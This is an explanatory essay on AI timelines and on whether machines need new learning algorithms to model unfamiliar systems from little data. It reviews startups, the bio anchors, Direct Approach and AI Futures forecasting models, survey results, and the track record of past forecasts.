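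Automated search can find new learning rules when people supply a suitable framework and a quick test. For general modelling, the test is harder to supply than the framework, because held-out loss measures only part of the ability.

### Companies looking for a new algorithm

Several well-known researchers have started companies because they think that current methods lack something important. They are working on different parts of the problem.

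Flapping Airplanes, founded by the brothers Ben and Asher Spector with Aidan Smith, focuses on data efficiency. It raised $180 million in early 2026 to train capable models without most of the internet's text. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and it had raised about $3 billion by the following spring. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that models generalise much worse than people and that progress would again depend more on research ideas than on scale. Safe Superintelligence has revealed very little about its methods.

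Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence want agents to learn from their own experience. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and his company raised about $1 billion in 2026. The main published evidence for Oak Lab's approach is Sutton's earlier work on networks that lose the ability to learn. Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that they aim to run a trillion-parameter system on 20 watts. At one byte per parameter, such a system would barely fit in the memory of 13 H100s, which draw about 9,000 watts at full load. A better learning rule alone is unlikely to reduce power use that much, so the goal probably also requires new hardware or a network that uses only a small part of itself at a time.

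Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025, and François Chollet are more concerned with how a machine represents an unfamiliar system. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in 2026 and is developing networks that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than every pixel. At Meta, his group trained such a network, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had not seen. The network learned this new skill quickly, but only after a great deal of pretraining. Chollet's company, Ndea, aims to combine neural networks with a search for short programs, much as WorldCoder does. He and Mike Knoop announced it in January 2025 without giving a funding total.

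The known funding comes to about $5 billion, roughly what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Some investors evidently consider a new algorithm worth the risk, but they may not expect any one company to succeed. An investment that would return 50 times the original stake breaks even on average with a 2% chance of success. Investors might also profit if a large laboratory bought a company for its staff.

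The founders' opinions count for more, since several of them helped invent methods that are now standard. But other researchers with similar records still work on large language models, and the founders disagree about what is missing. None of these companies is known to have an algorithm that learns a wide range of skills from as little data as a person needs. This is only weak evidence that they won't find one, because some work in secret and most are less than two years old.

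Labs such as Flapping Airplanes have enough money to try to find a better algorithm. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, as much computation as a human brain performs in its first thirty years, costs $700,000. The $180 million that Flapping Airplanes raised would pay for about 250 of these runs.

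## Forecasts of when such algorithms will arrive

Nobody seems to have published a careful forecast of when machines will be able to model almost any system from modest data. Forecasters have instead estimated when AI will replace its own researchers, do all office work or speed up economic growth. As of late 2026, prominent estimates range from 2027 to beyond 2040. Much of the disagreement is about whether progress comes from steady growth in computing and efficiency or from unpredictable breakthroughs.

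### Forecasting from compute

The most common method starts with a guess at how much compute it would take to train the system with existing algorithms. The forecaster then projects how much developers will spend on their largest training run, how much compute a dollar will buy, and by what factor better algorithms will reduce the compute needed. Multiplying the three gives the largest affordable run, measured in effective compute. The forecast date is the year when that run first exceeds the initial guess.

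Suppose the effective compute required is 1,000 times that of the largest run so far. Suppose also that each year spending triples, a dollar buys a third more computation, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute would then grow 3 × 1.33 × 3 = 12-fold a year and reach the requirement in ln 1000 / ln 12, or about 2.8 years.

With growth this fast, the date would be only 11 months later if the true requirement were ten times higher. The date is more sensitive to errors in the growth rate. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.2-fold to 10-fold a year. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, closing the gap takes 4.4 years at the lowest estimate and 1.9 years at the highest.

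The calculation assumes that existing algorithms would succeed with enough compute. If they wouldn't, there is no compute requirement to estimate, and the resulting date is meaningless.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain to set the requirement. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave most weight to the idea that such a system would be a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain. Her formula for the training compute is

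F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation for each second of experience, about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of lessons the network needs, which grows with the network's size in the same way as it did for networks of the time. H is the length of each lesson in seconds, meaning how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. H is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for running a company.

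Suppose the network needs 10^15 lessons and uses 10^16 FLOP per second. If each lesson lasts one second, training takes 10^16 × 10^15 = 10^31 FLOP. If each lasts four months, or about 10^7 seconds, training takes 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's median estimates cover this range, and she considered H, the length of a lesson, her biggest source of uncertainty.

Her formula assumes that the network needs far more data than a person does. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so 10^15 one-second lessons amount to a million 30-year lifetimes. If a better algorithm let the network learn from one lifetime of experience, the compute required would fall from 10^31 to 10^25 FLOP, less than it took to train Grok 4. Her main estimates therefore describe how AI could become transformative without learning as efficiently as people do.

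Cotra distinguished breakthroughs, which make an impossibly expensive task feasible, from incremental progress, for which she had data. She expected incremental progress to halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

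### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a model called the Direct Approach, which bases its forecast on a scaling law instead of the brain. It uses a hypothetical judge who reads a scientific manuscript and has to decide whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. The closer the language model's loss is to the lowest possible loss, the more text the judge has to read. If the loss is 0.01 nats per token above that minimum, an ideal judge gains about 0.01 nats of evidence from each token. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge needs 2.3 nats, or 230 tokens.

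Epoch's researchers guessed that a transformative model would have to withstand between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens of scrutiny, and that human judges need about 50 times as many tokens as an ideal judge. At a middle value of 20,000 tokens, an ideal judge would need 400, so the excess loss must be no more than 2.3/400, or 0.0058 nats. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues implies that a model this good takes about 10^34 FLOP to train.

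Epoch treats such figures as upper limits, because somebody may find a way to automate scientific reasoning that takes less compute than imitating scientists' writing. It therefore multiplies the number of powers of ten above 10^25 FLOP by 5/7. In this example, that reduces nine powers of ten to 6.4, which lowers the requirement to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

Epoch based its projection of algorithmic progress on the rate in image recognition, about 2.5-fold a year, but allowed for a different rate in other fields and limited the total gain. The final version of the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029. Epoch presented this as what current trends imply, not as its researchers' own view.

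The test in this model is also narrower than general modelling. A system with low loss on scientific papers can predict what scientists write, but it might still need many trials to make sense of a new instrument.

### What happens with other forecasters' inputs

Both models depend on forecasts of spending, prices and efficiency, and others have made such forecasts independently. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) and 89 experts on AI and other risks. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model.

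| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that enough compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | about 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

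The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, partly because their question was only about image recognition. Slower growth in spending affected the result most.

The same inputs had a similar effect on the Direct Approach. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, found that the median forecast was 2036 with Epoch's original settings, 2065 with the superforecasters' answers and 2052 with the experts'. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch had assumed 34% to 91%. Epoch later raised its figure to between 146% and 246%.

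The superforecasters themselves expected later dates still. They gave only a 3.75% chance that transformative AI, which the tournament defined as world output growing by more than 15% in any one year, would arrive before 2070. They gave a 13% chance that cheap AI would be able to replace human labour fully, or change the world as profoundly, by then.

Some of these inputs were already wrong when the forecasters submitted them. The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. But Epoch estimates that OpenAI had spent about $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed.

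Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute but far off on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. It cites Epoch's estimate that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. At Cotra's rate for algorithms, with the same growth in physical compute, effective compute would have grown about 4.6-fold a year, and a million-fold gap would take nine years to close instead of six. Astral Codex Ten considers her date for transformative AI about twenty years too late, though transformative AI has yet to arrive.

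### The AI Futures Model

Neither model lets AI speed up its own development, but the AI Futures Model, built by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, does. In it, human researchers, AI systems and chips together determine how fast software improves. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the coding and choose better experiments, and this speeds up software progress again. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

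The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute corresponds to full automation of coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) derives separate estimates from time horizons, the revenue of leading AI companies, and how much AI speeds up their programmers, and gives most weight to the last. A simplified version assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of about 20 when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The speedup minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

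The date depends on the present speedup, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower limit for the speedup, based on an experiment by METR. Starting from 1.04, the same growth would take nearly nine doublings and last until spring 2030.

In November Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast after concluding from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They therefore ran the model many times with different settings and kept only the runs that matched the new figure. In these runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. (A company with such a system would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers.) The date was later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speedup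 in May. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

The revised dates depend heavily on one estimate from one company, and other reasonable analyses of the same data give speedups as low as 1.1. Filtering the model's runs also doesn't explain why the August version was wrong. The group suggests several possible causes but has not settled on one.

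METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised an earlier version of the AI Futures Model for its complexity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls how quickly time horizons accelerate can move the predicted date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts nearly full automation of AI R&D in about 2032. That forecast was published in February, before most of this year's advances.

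An automated researcher would not necessarily be a general modeller, because it might be a superb programmer that still learns from huge amounts of data. Eli Lifland, one of the August forecasters, notes that the model assumes progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. If good data became scarce, that assumption would fail, and data efficiency would matter more.

### If progress depends on breakthroughs

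Suppose instead that general modelling needs an idea nobody has had, and that ideas this important come at random, on average once every six years. The expected number in t years is m = t/6. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of at least one is 1 - e^-m, and the chance of at least two is 1 - e^-m × (1 + m). For five years m is 0.83, so the chance of at least one such idea is 57% and the chance of at least two is 20%.

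| Average gap between breakthroughs | Chance of one within five years | Chance of two within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 81% | 50% |
| 6 years | 57% | 20% |
| 20 years | 22% | 3% |

An idea also takes time to develop. If scaling up a new algorithm takes two years, the last breakthrough has to come within three years for the system to exist within five. With an average of six years between breakthroughs, the chance of that falls to 39% if one breakthrough is needed and 9% if two are.

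The transformer and the training of models to reason at length make two breakthroughs since 2012, or about one every seven years, though two are too few to estimate the true rate well. Neither enabled machines to learn from as little data as humans do, so the breakthroughs that general modelling needs could be rarer.

Several findings support the assumption of steady growth. Loss falls smoothly as compute increases, and METR's time horizons have grown exponentially for years. On ARC-AGI-3, leading models went from below 1% to 99.9% within months, and no developer announced a new kind of learning algorithm in that time. Apparent breakthroughs may also consist mostly of existing ideas. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many had already recognised that attention, its central mechanism, helps a network pass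 information across long sequences.

Other evidence suggests that progress depends on breakthroughs. The transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could trace, so a forecaster who knew only the trend for LSTMs would have been badly wrong. Adding compute has also improved data efficiency only slowly. In the Slowrun, 277 times as much compute only doubled the saving in data.

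The better assumption therefore depends on which ability is being forecast. Forecasts that assume steady growth have been fairly accurate for text, code and other tasks with plentiful data. That growth has done much less to close the gap in how much data a learner needs. The evidence is mixed for unfamiliar systems, because models now learn small games from little experience, but only after an enormous amount of training.

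Breakthroughs could also become more frequent. If AI systems made important ideas arrive four times as often, the average gap between them would fall from six years to 18 months, and the chance of two arriving within five years would rise from 20% to 85%. So forecasters who expect AI research to be automated soon can accept that new ideas are necessary and still expect them quickly.

### Forecasting with almost no information

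In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a blog post for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked what someone should have believed about AI if they knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He assumed that each year of research has the same unknown chance of success, so each year of failure makes it more likely that the chance is low.

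The simplest version of this reasoning is Laplace's rule. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research, which is absurd for a goal as ambitious as AGI. If research began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 and had not succeeded by 2020, the rule still gives a 20% chance of success in the following 16 years.

Davidson instead set the starting chance by looking at comparable projects. If the first year's chance is one in b + 1, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is

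m / (b + n + m)

Laplace's rule sets b to 1. Setting b to 299 makes the first-year chance one in 300, and the formula then gives 4% for 2021 to 2036 and 18% for 2021 to 2100. These match Davidson's central estimates for a research field of ordinary size. He raised the estimates to 8% and 20% because the numbers of AI researchers and chips were growing unusually quickly.

One of his reference classes covers the case where AGI depends on a deep insight. He compared such an insight to the proof of a notable mathematical conjecture, and the historical record of those proofs suggested a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100. He gave this class the least weight because he doubted that developing AGI is much like proving a theorem.

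In 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures at a rate that the historical record gave no reason to expect. Learning algorithms are harder to check than proofs, but if AI systems can find them at a similarly unexpected rate, forecasts based on historical waiting times put their arrival much too late.

Davidson's method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. It was a sensible starting point for someone with no other evidence, and it shows that 64 years of failing to build AGI didn't justify confidence that it was far away. The recent results are far better evidence than how long researchers have been trying.

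### Surveys and forecasting platforms

In 2016, Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts, which has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, surveyed people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. About one in five replied, 352 in all. Their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question, as Alexander describes in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The median answer was 2061 for when machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, so the 77-year difference suggests that many respondents had no firm view.

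The 2022 survey had about 740 respondents. In a larger survey in 2023, 2,778 respondents forecast that AI would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but the two wordings still produced dates 69 years apart.

The surveys never asked about general modelling as such, but they included narrower milestones that depend on it.

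| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Play a randomly chosen game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 2021 | 2027 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 2024 | 2032 |
| Work out the physical laws of a complex virtual world | 2026 | 2027 |

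On the small games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra has come close to the first milestone in the year the 2016 respondents expected it to be reached. The Atari milestone was harder than they expected, since EfficientZero V2 still needed two hours of play per game in 2024.

A survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) came closer to the question of new algorithms. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question gave no date, so people who expected a new approach to succeed within two years could have given the same answer as people who expected it to take fifty. It also left open what counts as a current approach, such as whether the term includes reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which was new in late 2024 and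 is now routine.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel of more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. In the first results, the experts on average gave a 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030, in which AI can compress years of research into days or weeks. The panel can show how opinions change over time, but its surveys too ask what AI will achieve, not which algorithm it will use.

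Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, drew 267 forecasters, whose median answer was 95%. The mean was 85%, which implies that a minority gave much lower probabilities. This result is compatible with the AAAI survey, because a new learning rule for neural networks could still count as deep learning. A forecaster could be certain that the first AGI will be based on deep learning and also that machines need a new learning algorithm.

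Metaculus has a decent record on AI, though a weaker one than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule in both groups, but by less on the AI questions. That may mean that AI is hard to predict or that the site's questions about it are harder.

### What individuals expected in late 2026

Patel's revised forecast was among the most widely discussed. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that systems at least as good as the top experts in every field would follow by 2030. He changed his mind because of progress in mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in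 2026, mostly by persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. He thinks these abilities are even more useful in AI research than in mathematics, because laboratories care whether a method works, not whether anyone understands why.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will improve itself by many orders of magnitude within three years on a fixed supply of chips and data. He doesn't think the evidence justifies a higher probability. But he also expects AI systems to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027, so someone who defined general modelling by such a test could date its arrival more than a decade before full automation.

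Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects data inefficiency to disappear fairly quickly after that, because automated researchers would find ways to fix it. So he expects general modelling to be a result of automated research, not a condition for it.

Others responded to the same evidence with varying urgency. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that small differences in acceleration can shift the dates a great deal,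 and that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier.

Two founders of DeepMind also expect AGI soon, but they define it differently from each other. In November 2026, Digg reported that Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis proposes testing whether a system trained on the knowledge of 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which would be a demanding test of general modelling.

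Hassabis has also said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. If these came once every six years on average, the chance of two within three years would be 9%. His date therefore implies either that present methods may be enough or that breakthroughs will come much faster.

Researchers who consider a new paradigm necessary tend to give later dates. Ilya Sutskever gave the forecast closest to general modelling, estimating in his 2025 interview with Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Sutton has for years given about a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and 50% by 2040. Neither has published a calculation behind his figures, and both gave them before the results of 2026.

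### The record of past forecasts

Some forecasts of AI have been too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, was too optimistic in 1965 when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The researchers who answered the 2016 survey expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021 and to beat the best players of Angry Birds by 2020, but Alexander found that neither had happened by 2023.

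By his count, the 2016 respondents predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents did much worse, with nine milestones arriving earlier than they expected and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside their 90% confidence intervals. Some had happened before the survey. ChatGPT reached five others within about three months, though the median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years.

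Alexander suggests that many people answer with a length of time that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the year. This would explain how similar answers could look accurate in 2016 and foolish in 2022. The median milestone date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six years later if everyone had answered this way, and stayed about the same if they had real knowledge of the dates.

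Forecasts for mathematics were the furthest off. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems worthy of the top journals. The 2016 respondents had expected this in 2066, and the 2022 respondents in 2037. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. This happened about a year after the forecast.

Experts have underestimated how much AI would gain from scale in fields with abundant text and quick checks. Several of the milestones they expected too early required a robot to handle objects or a system to learn from little experience. Forecasters who now extrapolate from AI's progress on proofs to every kind of learning could again expect such milestones too early, although scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the gap between the two kinds of task is narrowing.

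Detailed scenarios are easier to grade. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate its own research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. With later data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters graded their own work, but they had committed to specific numbers in advance, which few others do.

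Anthropic predicted that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners across many fields could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. With weeks left before the predicted date, AI has done work of that standard in mathematics but not in most other fields.

Experienced forecasters still change their dates by a year or more. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. Ten months later, the lowest estimate in his group was a 35% chance that such AI would arrive before 2028.
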